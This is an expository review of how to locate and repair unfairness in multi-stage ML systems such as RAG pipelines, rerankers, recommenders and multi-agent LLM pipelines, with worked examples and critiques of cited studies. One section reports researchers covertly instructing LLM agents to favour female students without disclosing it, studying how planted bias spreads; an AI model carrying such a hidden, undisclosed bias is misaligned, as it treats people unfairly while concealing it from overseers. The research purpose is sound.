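In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) vary the input to a RAG system and keep its components fixed. They made 21 versions of each of 100 short texts, adding a different mention of race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each version, for a total of 2,100 altered texts. The system then classified each text as positive, negative or neutral, using four similar comments retrieved from a large collection. The added words should not affect the classification.

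The number of toxic comments among the four retrieved comments changed in 599 cases (28.5 percent). The final classification changed in 18 percent of cases with Mistral 7B, 30 percent with Llama 3.2 3B and 33 percent with Nemotron 8B. Mentions of race accounted for almost half of the changes in both retrieval and final classification, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. Oliveira and colleagues take the fact that the order is the same at both stages as strong evidence that the retriever is the main source of the failures.

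The order would also match if the retriever and the generators were each independently more sensitive to race. The order also depends partly on how many of the 21 mentions were about race. All three generators used the same retriever, yet Nemotron's classification changed almost twice as often as Mistral's, so the generator has a large influence on the result.

A simulated repair could separate the two explanations. The analyst would give the generator the altered text and the comments retrieved for the original text. If the classification still changed, the generator would be reacting to the added words. Giving it the original text with the comments retrieved for the altered text would show the retriever's effect. Adding harmless words of similar length would show how often any change to a text changes which comments are retrieved.

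Rerankers seem to add little unfairness of their own, at least by one measure. Samuel and colleagues' substitution tests showed that better relevance hardly changed fairness. They also compared rerankers that write out their reasoning with those that don't. On a list that combined two kinds of search, a reasoning reranker scored 0.339 for fairness and a similar one without reasoning scored 0.336. On the nearly ideal list, reasoning rerankers scored slightly higher for fairness than the others if they judged documents one at a time, and slightly lower if they compared several documents.

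Samuel and colleagues report that every reranker's output was statistically equivalent in fairness to the list it received. But they defined equivalence as a difference of less than 0.05, and all the average scores in the study lie between 0.333 and 0.353, so the test could hardly have detected a difference of the size these rerankers produce. The study also evaluated only the rankings, not the answers generated from them. Reordering documents within the top ten might barely change the fairness score but still change an answer, since generators weight documents differently depending on their position.

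### Why the studies blame different parts

Some of the disagreement comes from the document collections. Zhao and colleagues used the same generators and retriever for politics and gender, but their results suggest that a different component causes the unfairness in each. The table gives their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, where negative numbers mean a lean towards liberal views on politics or towards men on gender.

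| | Politics | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All documents in the collection | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| First document retrieved | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Generator without documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Generator with one document | −0.30 | −0.80 |

On politics, the collection is balanced and the generator is the most biased component, so retrieval makes the answers more balanced. On gender, the generator is nearly neutral, but three quarters of the biographies are about men and the retriever ranks a man's biography first 90 percent of the time, so the answers lean towards men as strongly as the documents do.

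A component's own gap can also mislead when the model refuses to answer. Without documents, Mistral had a gender lean of zero because it refused every question. With one document, it answered nearly all of them and leaned towards men by 0.78. Analysts should report how often the system answers alongside the lean of its answers.

Changing the generator can reverse the effect of retrieval. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven generators whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements, with and without retrieved documents. Without documents, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B each agreed with 5.9 percent. With web pages from a neural retriever, agreement rose to 25.0 percent for the 8B model and fell to 4.7 percent for the 70B model. Testing these two generators without retrieval would not have predicted this difference.

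Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size largely determines whether retrieval helps, but the choice of retriever and documents still mattered for small models. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, agreed with 17 percent of the statements when it used keyword search on Wikipedia and with 57 percent when it used the neural retriever on web pages. Neither choice would appear to make much difference in an experiment that used only the 70B model.

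The size of the intervention also affects the result. Kim and colleagues varied the embedder's bias across a very wide range, while Wu and colleagues swapped one standard retriever for another. Even with identical measures and documents, Kim and colleagues' experiment would tend to find a larger effect. Whether a component is "most influential" therefore depends on which alternatives the researchers tried.

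The sensitivities estimated from Kim and colleagues' political results show how much the choice of retriever can also affect the verdict on the generator.

| Lean of the embedder | Answers with Llama 8B | Answers with Llama 405B | Effect of swapping the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 (original) | −0.50 | −0.47 | 0.03 |
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The generators seem interchangeable with the original embedder, but with an embedder that leans conservative, the choice of generator determines whether the answers are neutral or clearly conservative. The two components interact because the larger model follows the retrieved documents more closely. Testing several retrievers with several generators reveals this interaction, while swapping one part of a single system does not.

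The generators in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, so the reported sensitivities probably don't apply to current models. An analyst can measure them again with the same methods.

### When agents read one another's work

In a multi-agent system, several language models work on a task and use one another's output. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the 2024 study) made chosen agents biased, the opposite of a simulated repair, and measured how much of the bias reached the final result.

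The task was to predict which school students would fail a course, using data on 395 students of mathematics and 649 students of Portuguese. In the most elaborate of three pipelines, an explanation agent summarises patterns in the data, and a prediction agent uses the summary to estimate each student's risk. A conventional statistical model makes a separate estimate. If the prediction agent and the statistical model predict the same outcome, the system uses the statistical model's estimate. Otherwise, a judge agent decides.

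To bias an agent, the researchers added an instruction to favour female students in borderline cases without mentioning it. They measured the effect as

$$F = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

where b is the predicted failure rate before the instruction and r the rate after it, f is the favoured group and o the other group. If predicted failures fall from 30 to 22 percent for women and rise from 30 to 33 percent for men, the effect is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. The table shows the effects in the mathematics data.

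| Model used for all agents | Prediction agent biased | Explanation agent biased | Judge biased | Sum | All three biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

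Wu and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems amplify bias beyond the sum of the separate effects, and that similar patterns appear across models. The table clearly supports this only for Gemini 3, where the joint effect is almost double the sum. For GPT-5.4, the joint effect exceeds the sum by only 0.033, with a standard error of about 0.05. For the other three models, the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

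In the Portuguese data, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects for three of the five models, but never by more than the errors could easily explain. In a simpler pipeline with only two agents, Wu and colleagues describe the joint effect as less than the sum. Still, for every model in the table, biasing all three agents had a larger effect than biasing any one of them.

The pipeline's design probably explains the Gemini result. If only the prediction agent is biased, its disagreements with the statistical model go to an unbiased judge. If only the judge is biased, few cases reach it. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates more disagreements and the judge settles them in favour of women. Biasing the judge alone had an effect of 0.008, so auditors who tested one agent at a time would have concluded that the judge was harmless. But biasing it after the other two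 agents raised the total effect by 0.225, from 0.141 to 0.366.

The statistical model still protected well against a single biased agent. When only the prediction agent was biased, the average effect across the five models was 0.205 in the two-agent pipeline and 0.054 in the pipeline with a statistical model and a judge. But these experiments show how a planted bias spreads, and unplanned biases may behave differently.

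Bias may also grow without a planted instruction. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, an Anthropic test that asks for a yes-or-no decision about one person. In their version, agents must choose among three people of different ages, genders and races, for example to decide who gets priority for an organ transplant. Each agent assigns a probability to each person, explains its reasoning and passes both on. The researchers use the Gini coefficient to measure how uneven the probabilities are, with 0 meaning all three are equal and 1 meaning one person has a probability of 1. By their formula, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.4, while 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.6.

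In a chain of four identical agents, the average score rose from one agent to the next for all eight models tested. Giving the agents different professions or tasks, or connecting them in more complex ways, did not stop the overall rise. An agent assigned to reflect on the earlier reasoning reduced the score for some models, but the score rose again at the next step. Adding a neutral, factual text made the probabilities more uneven, so retrieving documents could have the same effect.

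The Gini coefficient measures how certain the agents are of their choices, not the disparity between groups. If the agents became more certain about choosing a woman in half of the scenarios and a man in the other half, the score would rise even though neither gender gained overall. Li and colleagues report consistent preferences for younger people, women and Black people, but the rising scores don't show how much those preferences grew along the chain.

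Since all four agents are copies of the same model, none of them is a faulty component. Any of them would produce the first agent's score without the others' reasoning, so the rise must come from passing that reasoning on. To locate the cause, an analyst would have to alter the connections, for instance by hiding the earlier agents' probabilities or explanations, and rerun the chain.

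## Does a simulated repair predict what a real repair achieves?

A simulated repair edits recorded scores, but a company usually has to retrain a model to change what users see. When Wang and colleagues simulated repairs to a large production recommender, repairing every signal nearly closed the gap between the groups. Retraining may not have the same effect, because a new model can differ from the old one in ways that edited scores don't capture.

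### A recommender with three signals

The recommender combines a click signal with two signals that predict user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues applied distribution matching to each signal separately and then to all three. In the table, the remaining gap is group B's pairwise accuracy minus group A's, so a negative value means accuracy is higher for group A.

| Repaired signal | Its own gap before repair | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Remaining gap | Effect of the repair |
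|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.586 | 0.741 | 0.155 | – |
| Click | 0.102 | 0.620 | 0.708 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.178 | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.108 | 0.602 | 0.727 | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| All three | – | 0.678 | 0.655 | −0.024 | 0.178 |

The click signal's own gap is almost the same as satisfaction 2's, but repairing the click signal removes about twice as much of the final gap. A company that audited its models one by one would have treated the two as equally urgent.

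The separate effects sum to 0.174, close to the joint effect of 0.178. An analyst who ran only the three single repairs could have predicted the change of sign and a final gap of −0.020. If the sign is ignored, the gap seems to fall by only 0.131, and the repairs seem to overlap. In the simulated data with two biased signals, most of the joint effect was interaction, because the groups hardly overlapped. In the production system, each group already wins many of the mixed pairs, which probably explains why single repairs work better there. Wang and colleagues don't report repairs of two signals at a time, so there may be interactions that cancel out.

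Two variants of the repair both put the signals in the same order, with satisfaction 1 first and satisfaction 2 last. One variant matches scores separately among clicked and unclicked items, and the other matches the differences between scores within mixed pairs.

The variants differ more in their assumptions about accuracy. Ordinary matching of all three signals raises accuracy for group A and lowers it for group B. Matching the differences raises group A's accuracy to 0.763 and leaves group B's at 0.741. The calculation does not show that engineers could build a model that raises accuracy this much for group A without lowering it for group B.

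### Retraining with a fairness penalty

A common way to make the real repair is to retrain a model with a penalty for scoring the groups differently. Distribution matching imitates the result without changing the training. One such penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of numbers differ. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, describe the method. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error. The penalty gives it a second aim:

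$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}$$

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the model will give up for fairness. If a and a′ are scores from group A, and b and b′ are scores from group B, then

$$\text{MMD} = \text{average}\,k(a,a') + \text{average}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\text{average}\,k(a,b), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/l^2}$$

Strictly, this is the square of the discrepancy. The function k measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by l. If scores are as similar across groups as within them, the three terms cancel.

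Suppose both scores in group A are 0.5, the scores in group B are 0.4 and 0.6, and l is 0.1. Average similarity is 1 within group A, 0.51 within group B and 0.37 between the groups, so the MMD is 1 + 0.51 − 0.74 = 0.77. An older penalty, based on the correlation between score and group, would be zero because both groups average 0.5. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) explains that, with enough data, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

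To make rankings fairer, Prost and colleagues penalize the model when the difference in score between a clicked item and an ignored one depends on the clicked item's group. In their own production recommender, the correlation penalty cut the pairwise gap by 60 percent, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65 percent, leaving about 14 percent of the original.

Prost and colleagues compare retrained models with the original system and with one another. Their results show that a real repair can work, but not whether a simulation would have predicted how well the repair worked.

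### Why a retrained model behaves differently

Retraining usually achieves only part of a repair. Distribution matching brings a signal's own gap close to zero by construction, whereas a training penalty has to be balanced against accuracy. When Prost and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data, the correlation penalty reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85 to 65 percent. MMD brought the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83 percent. In some experiments in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, a larger λ removed less of the group information.

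If one team can close most of its model's gap and another only a little, the order of the signals may change. For example, satisfaction 2 would reduce the final gap by 0.027 if its repair achieved 90 percent of the simulated effect, while satisfaction 1 would reduce it by only 0.024 at 30 percent.

Retraining can also change how widely a model's scores are spread, which affects how much influence its signal has. Wang and colleagues simulated an extreme case by replacing a signal with one that gives every clicked item a score of p and every unclicked item 1 − p. When p is above 0.5, this signal ranks all pairs correctly, so its own gap is zero.

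| Replaced signal | Final gap with p = 0.51 | Final gap with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.172 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.110 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.148 | 0.035 |

With p = 0.51, a perfectly accurate and fair click signal makes the system slightly less fair than before. The clicked item's score is only 4 percent higher than the other's, so the two satisfaction signals determine the order of nearly every pair. With p = 0.9, the clicked item's score is nine times as high, and the click signal usually determines the order. A penalty that pulls the groups' scores together may also narrow the range of all the scores, which would give the other signals more influence. Distribution matching misses this effect because it keeps one group's original scores.

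Distribution matching also preserves the order of items within each group, but a retrained model may stop using a feature that favoured one group and so change that order. Its scores would then correlate differently with those of the other signals. As the example of the four books showed, that alone can determine whether fair signals produce a fair list.

Accuracy may also change unevenly. Beutel and colleagues retrained a production ranker with a correlation penalty to help a subgroup that makes up about 0.2 percent of items. Before retraining, in pairs with one item from the subgroup and one from outside it, accuracy was 35.6 percent higher when the clicked item came from outside. Retraining cut this gap to 2.6 percent, partly by making the ranker less accurate for items outside the subgroup. In pairs drawn from a single group, the gap rose slightly, from 14.9 to 16.7 percent, which a simulation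 that preserves the order within each group cannot predict.

### Improvements that backfire

The simulation holds the rest of the system fixed. But often one model's output is an input to another, and engineers retrain the second model after changing the first. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where improving the first model makes the second worse, even after the second is retrained. The paper calls these self-defeating improvements.

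To explain them, they divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let ℓ be average error, w the downstream model as trained, and w* the best possible model. Let w_v be the best possible model that has to use the upstream model's output, and w_vH the best one of the type the engineers have chosen, such as a linear model. Then

$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w_v)-\ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{\ell(w_{vH})-\ell(w_v)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\ell(w)-\ell(w_{vH})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

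- Upstream error grows if the new upstream model is better by its own measure but loses information that the downstream model needs.
- Approximation error grows if the new output is more informative but too complicated for the chosen type of downstream model.
- Estimation error grows if the downstream model would need more training examples to learn how to use the new output.

Suppose the upstream part of the error is 0.05, the approximation part is 0.02 and the third part is 0.03. If an upgrade cuts the upstream part to 0.03 but raises the approximation part to 0.06, total error rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

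When two upstream models feed one downstream model, the upstream part also includes a compatibility error, which depends on how well those two upstream models fit together. Their mistakes may have cancelled out, so correcting one model's mistakes exposes the other's. Or the improved model may become so similar to the other one that it no longer adds anything.

The experiment used a system that detects cars and pedestrians in pairs of photographs from two side-by-side cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two photographs, which is larger for nearby objects. The system converts disparity to distance and passes the result to the detectors. Training the upstream model on a different objective reduced its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector. The table gives average precision for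 detection in three dimensions, where higher is better.

| Upstream model | Cars, detector 1 | Cars, detector 2 | Pedestrians, detector 1 | Pedestrians, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.9 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 43.0 |
| Improved | 38.8 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 43.1 |
| True disparity | 68.1 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 62.2 |

The last row is in effect a simulated repair. It suggests that better disparity estimates would help greatly, yet actually improving them made three of the four results worse. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, so the drops of about one point for cars might be due to chance. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is harder to explain that way.

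Wu and colleagues trace the problem for cars to upstream error: the new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away. Pedestrians should have been easier to detect, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. But the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have impaired what they learned about nearby ones. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved upstream model raised precision from 30.5 to 34.2 for detector 1 and from 44.1 to 46.1 for detector 2. Detector 1 still did no better than it had in the original system.

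The experiment measured accuracy, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether making an upstream model fairer can make a downstream model less fair. This seems possible because each part of the error can grow more for one group than for another. For instance, a ranker that has to learn how to use a new click signal will have fewer examples from a small group, so its estimation error may rise most for that group.

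### How much could be chance?

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models that differ in fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks 50 times each and found that fairness varied widely while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Fairness still varied when they used methods designed to reduce bias.

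Most of the variation in fairness between runs came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. When runs shared the same order but started from different random weights, their fairness rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared the starting weights but not the order, the correlation was 0.04. The latest examples strongly influence the model, and its predictions are least stable for under-represented groups. This is a concern for a ranker like the one Beutel and colleagues studied, which trains continuously and serves a very small subgroup.

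Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, may not make results repeatable. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) reports an experiment in which fairness measures differed by up to 12.6 percent between models trained in the same way with the same seed. The repair itself can also be random. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), results varied even though the seeds of all the classifiers were fixed, because the tool that adjusted their decisions also made random choices.

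Resampling the test data, the usual way to get error bars, doesn't capture the variation that comes from retraining a model. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, retrained each of their models 100 times. Resampling the test data usually gave a standard deviation of about 0.015 or less for the F1 score, a measure of accuracy. For transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, retraining gave a standard deviation of more than 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. They did not tune the models for each task, so a well-tuned production model may vary less.

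Simple models can be very stable. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) ran a repair based on logistic regression 20 times, with a different seed each time. For gender and residency, the repair changed the same number of predictions in every run. For age, it changed 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. An analyst therefore has to measure the variation in the system being studied.

### What a proper validation would involve

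To check a diagnosis, the company should write down the simulation's predictions, then retrain each component several times and compare the results with those predictions. It should also retrain the unrepaired system on the same data, because the gap may have changed since the company recorded the log. The company should check both whether repairing every component closes the gap and which single repair helps most, because the simulation could be right about the first but wrong about the second.

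The number of runs needed depends on how close the components' repairs are in effect. Suppose the final gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, and retraining on average leaves the gaps that the simulation predicted: 0.076 for satisfaction 1, 0.089 for clicks and 0.125 for satisfaction 2. With one run of each, clicks would look like a better repair than satisfaction 1 about a third of the time. The difference between them would reach twice its standard error after about 20 runs of each. Separating clicks from satisfaction 2 would take about three runs of each. The company should resample both the runs and the test data and report how often each component comes first. If none does so consistently, it should report a tie.

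Retraining a production model twenty times may cost too much. Ganesh and colleagues found that measuring fairness at many points late in a single training run can substitute for retraining. The spread in fairness across 200 such points closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. They tested this on small classifiers, so a company with a large ranker should compare the two spreads at least once before relying on a single run.

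When the signals work in parallel, an analyst can find out why a prediction failed by putting the retrained model's scores into the old log, keeping the other signals' recorded scores, and recomputing the ranking. If the recomputed gap differs from the simulated one, the simulation used unrealistic scores. If the two gaps match but the live system behaves differently, something else has changed, such as the other models or the users.

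The last step is a live experiment in which the company randomly assigns users to systems with different repairs. This captures how each repair changes what people see and click, which no log can contain. The company can measure the pairwise gap with randomly chosen pairs of items, as Beutel and colleagues did. To distinguish gaps of 0.089 and 0.076 at two standard errors, it would need more than 20,000 clicked mixed pairs for each group under each repair. That is easy for two large groups. But if a group makes up 0.2 percent of the candidates, only about 0.4 percent of random pairs will be mixed, so the company would need millions of clicks.

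Few published studies come close to this standard. According to *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), most research on recommenders reports a single run with no measure of variation. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed studies that test bias repairs under retraining, in simulations or with live users, and found that 54 percent measured only performance. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to use performance measures. Beutel and colleagues did measure fairness. They reported a model picked at random from several test versions, which avoids choosing a lucky one but doesn't show how much the versions differed. Most of their live experiments found no change in overall engagement.

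Even careful validation on one system would provide little evidence of how well simulated repair works in general. With three components, a method that ranks them at random gets the whole order right one time in six. Testing simulated repair in general would require many systems, or one with many components, and a comparison with simpler guides such as each component's own gap.

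## Which component should be repaired first?

The component with the largest share of the disparity is often not the best one to repair first. A team also has to consider how much of the fault it can fix in practice, whether the repair needs group labels, how much time it would take, how much accuracy it would lose, and whether a later stage will undo the gain.

### Blame and value for money

Suppose a job site has a gap of 0.20 between large and small employers, and its analysts have made these invented estimates.

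| Component | Shapley share of the gap | Fall from a perfect repair alone | Fall expected in practice | Weeks of work | Expected fall per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Application model | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 |
| Combination weights | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 |

The retriever accounts for half of the gap, but ten weeks of work on it would only reduce the gap to 0.16. Repairing the application model and the weights would take five weeks and reduce the gap to 0.13, if their effects are additive.

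The fall per week is only a rough guide. A team with exactly four weeks should repair the application model, because repairing the weights gives a smaller fall and there isn't time for both. Accuracy can also change the order. If repairing the application model would lose 3 percent of applications and managers accept a loss of at most 1 percent, the weights come first and the retriever second.

Repairs also differ in the group labels they need. Retraining a model with a fairness penalty needs labels only for the training data, while giving each group its own cut-off in the retriever needs a label for every item in the index. A job site that has labelled only a sample of its vacancies can retrain the model this way but can't set a cut-off for each group.

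A later stage can cancel a repair completely. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 2 jobs, and a first step that favours minority applicants selects 15 majority and 5 minority interviewees. If the hiring managers then favour majority interviewees three to one, the company hires 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants on average, the same as if both steps had treated the groups alike.

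The earliest stage may not be the best one to repair first, even though everything later depends on it. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared repairs by their effect on accuracy in language-model pipelines that lose information when one stage hands a problem to the next. When only one stage could see the original problem again, accuracy was higher if that was the stage after the loss rather than the stage before it, for all seven models and on both benchmarks. With Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem to the later stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 percentage points that the pipeline could regain, while showing it to the earlier stage reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. The same repair is harder in a ranking system, because a ranker can't reconsider vacancies that the retriever removed unless the site fetches them again.

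Diagnosis still matters. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) compared repairs to a hiring system made up of several language-model agents, using a score called fairness burden, where lower is better. Instructions aimed at the diagnosed problems cut the total burden from 8.59 to 2.38. General instructions not tied to particular places in the process left it almost unchanged at 8.84. They reduced the burden in the agents' procedure from 18.41 to 7.60 but raised the burden in the outcomes from 3.80 to 11.29. The comparison covers only changes to prompts.

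### Spending a budget across a pipeline

Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline Interventions*, treat the choice as a mathematical problem. Their main example is a society in which people pass from a family background through schools and colleges to a job. The model has k layers, each with up to w positions. People start at a position in the first layer, move at random from layer to layer, and receive a reward that depends on where they finish. If M_t holds the probabilities of moving from layer t to the next, R lists the final rewards and e_u marks starting position u, the expected reward of group u is

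$$V_u = R^\top M_{k-1} \cdots M_2 M_1 e_u$$

A planner can change the probabilities, subject to a budget B:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \sum_{i,j} \left| M_t(i,j) - M_t^0(i,j) \right| \le B$$

where M⁰ holds the original probabilities. Raising one probability by 0.1 costs 0.2, because another has to fall by the same amount.

Suppose the retriever keeps a small employer's vacancy with probability 0.2, and the ranker then shows it with probability 0.5, for an overall chance of 0.10. Suppose also that the same effort could raise either probability by 0.2. Repairing the retriever would raise the overall chance to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, while repairing the ranker would raise it to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. When the same effort raises each step's probability by the same amount, the best step to repair is the one with the lowest probability.

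Maximising the average reward tends to favour large groups, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study two fairness objectives that maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. The ex-post version requires the planner to choose a single plan, while the ex-ante version allows a lottery over plans, and each group's expected reward is calculated before the draw.

A single plan and a random choice between plans can give different results. Suppose two groups of vacancies each have to pass two steps of their own, all four probabilities start at zero, and the budget is 4. A single plan that treats the groups equally raises every probability to 0.5, so each group has a chance of 0.25. If the planner instead tosses a coin and spends the whole budget on one group, both of that group's probabilities rise to 1. Each group then has an expected chance of 0.5, although one group's actual chance will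 stay at zero.

To find a good single plan, the algorithm works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it tries different ways of dividing the remaining budget and different distributions of people across positions. Because it has already solved the later layers, it can find the best change at the current layer with a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The result can be as close to the optimum as the planner wants. The running time grows moderately with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of positions per layer. For the ex-ante version, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to groups that are doing badly and finds the best plan for those weights. It then draws at random from the plans it has found.

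Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the number of positions is unlimited, no efficient algorithm can always guarantee the worst-off group even half of the best achievable reward, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds with as few as 17 layers. A company choosing among five components can avoid this obstacle by testing all 32 combinations of repairs.

They also calculate how much helping the worst-off group can lower the average reward. The price of fairness is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward under a plan that is best for the worst-off group. With a budget of up to 2, it can be almost as large as w. This happens when nearly everyone starts in one position but the fair plan has to divide the budget among all w positions. For a larger budget B, the worst case is 2w/B, so ten groups and a budget of 5 give a price of up to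 4. Once the budget reaches 2w, the fair plan no longer lowers the average reward, provided that the planner can change every probability.

The model leaves out competition. In it, one group's chances can improve without reducing another's, but a page with ten places can show a new vacancy only by dropping an old one. Calculating a repair's effect on a ranking therefore requires re-sorting the list rather than multiplying probabilities.

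### What fairness at every stage costs

Instead of choosing one component, a company might order every team to make its own stage fair. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, measure how much this reduces the quality of the final selection. A process is locally fair if it selects from both groups at equal rates at every stage, and globally fair if the rates are equal at the end. Local fairness guarantees global fairness, but not the reverse. The price of local fairness is

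$$\text{PoLF} = \frac{\text{best precision with global fairness}}{\text{best precision with local fairness}}$$

where precision is the share of selected candidates who are good.

An invented example shows where the loss comes from. A site has 100 vacancies from large employers and 100 from small ones, and half of each group are good. Its retriever identifies the good vacancies from large employers but can't distinguish good from bad among those from small employers. The ranker identifies all good vacancies. The retriever passes 120 vacancies to the ranker, which shows 40 from each group.

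| | Passed on, large | Passed on, small | Good vacancies shown | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair at both stages | 60 | 60 | 40 + 30 | 87.5% |
| Fair at the end only | 40 | 80 | 40 + 40 | 100% |

Requiring local fairness causes a loss by a factor of 1/0.875 = 1.14. The retriever needs to pass on more vacancies from the group it models less accurately, and local fairness rules that out.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that the price can't exceed 1 divided by the share of candidates selected at the end, or 1 divided by the share of good candidates, whichever is smaller. They also computed optimal two-stage selections for three public datasets, choosing 30 percent of candidates, and found prices as high as 1.6. A ratio of 1.6 means a 37.5 percent loss of precision, not the 60 percent stated in the paper's introduction. In the globally fair selections, the groups' first-stage pass rates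 differed by up to 60 percentage points.

The price was generally lower when the first stage had information about each candidate's group, because it could then select the best candidates from each group at equal rates. Without that information, selection had to be more cautious. When the groups were hidden at the first stage, though, the best globally fair selection tended to be nearly fair at that stage too. However, in some cases where only the second stage had group information, both the price and the first-stage inequality were high.

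These calculations assume that the company knows exactly how likely each type of candidate is to be good. A company with biased estimates can't count on a later stage to make the right correction, so the true advantage of waiting until the end may be smaller.

### Repairing the combination rule

The weights that combine the signals are often the easiest component to change, because no model needs retraining. Testing new weights on live users still takes time, so Hsu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on earlier ones. A statistical model predicts how untested weights will perform and how uncertain each prediction is, and the method then picks the most promising weights to test.

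Hsu and colleagues optimise the average usefulness of the recommendations and the equality between groups of users at the same time. If μ_g is the average usefulness for group g and there are G groups, their equality score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{G}{G-1} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left( \frac{\mu_g}{\sum_h \mu_h} - \frac{1}{G} \right)^2$$

Equality is 1 when all groups benefit equally and 0 when one group gets everything. In the earlier example with one set of weights for everyone, the attractive-sounding vacancy was worth 1.9 to group 1 and 0.9 to group 0, while the vacancy that fitted the user's background was worth 1.5 to group 1 and 1.3 to group 0. If group 1 makes up 80 percent of users, switching from the first vacancy to the second raises equality from 0.87 to 0.99 but lowers average usefulness from 1.70 to 1.46.

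Neither choice is better on both measures, so the method searches for a range of good compromises. It narrows the weights to those expected to extend this range the most, then tests the ones with the highest expected equality.

The experiments used data on films (MovieLens), clothing (ModCloth) and electronics, plus one synthetic dataset. In each, one group made up 80 percent of users, and the prediction models were about equally accurate for both groups. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with random search and with Bayesian optimisation for usefulness alone. They ran each method 20 times, with 20 trials per run. Their method achieved significantly better equality than both alternatives on all four datasets. On the electronics data, random search achieved slightly higher average usefulness than their method, and it also did better than optimising for usefulness alone. Almost any weights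 worked fairly well there, so a careful search could improve little.

The researchers simulated the groups' conflicting preferences, and for clothing and electronics they also reversed one of the two recorded outcomes so that the outcomes would compete. The results are good evidence that tuning can find a compromise when users want different things, but they don't show how much a real site would gain.

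### Repairing only the reranker

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* for repairing a RAG system through its reranker alone. They first rule out the other components. A document collection can't be trained and would have to be rebuilt, while a generator is expensive to retrain and usually serves many purposes. Retraining the retriever for fairness may make it miss relevant documents, which no later stage can recover. The retriever also encodes documents before it receives the question, so it has limited ability to make corrections that depend on both. A reranker can make these corrections because it processes the question and the document together, and changing it leaves the retrieved set intact.

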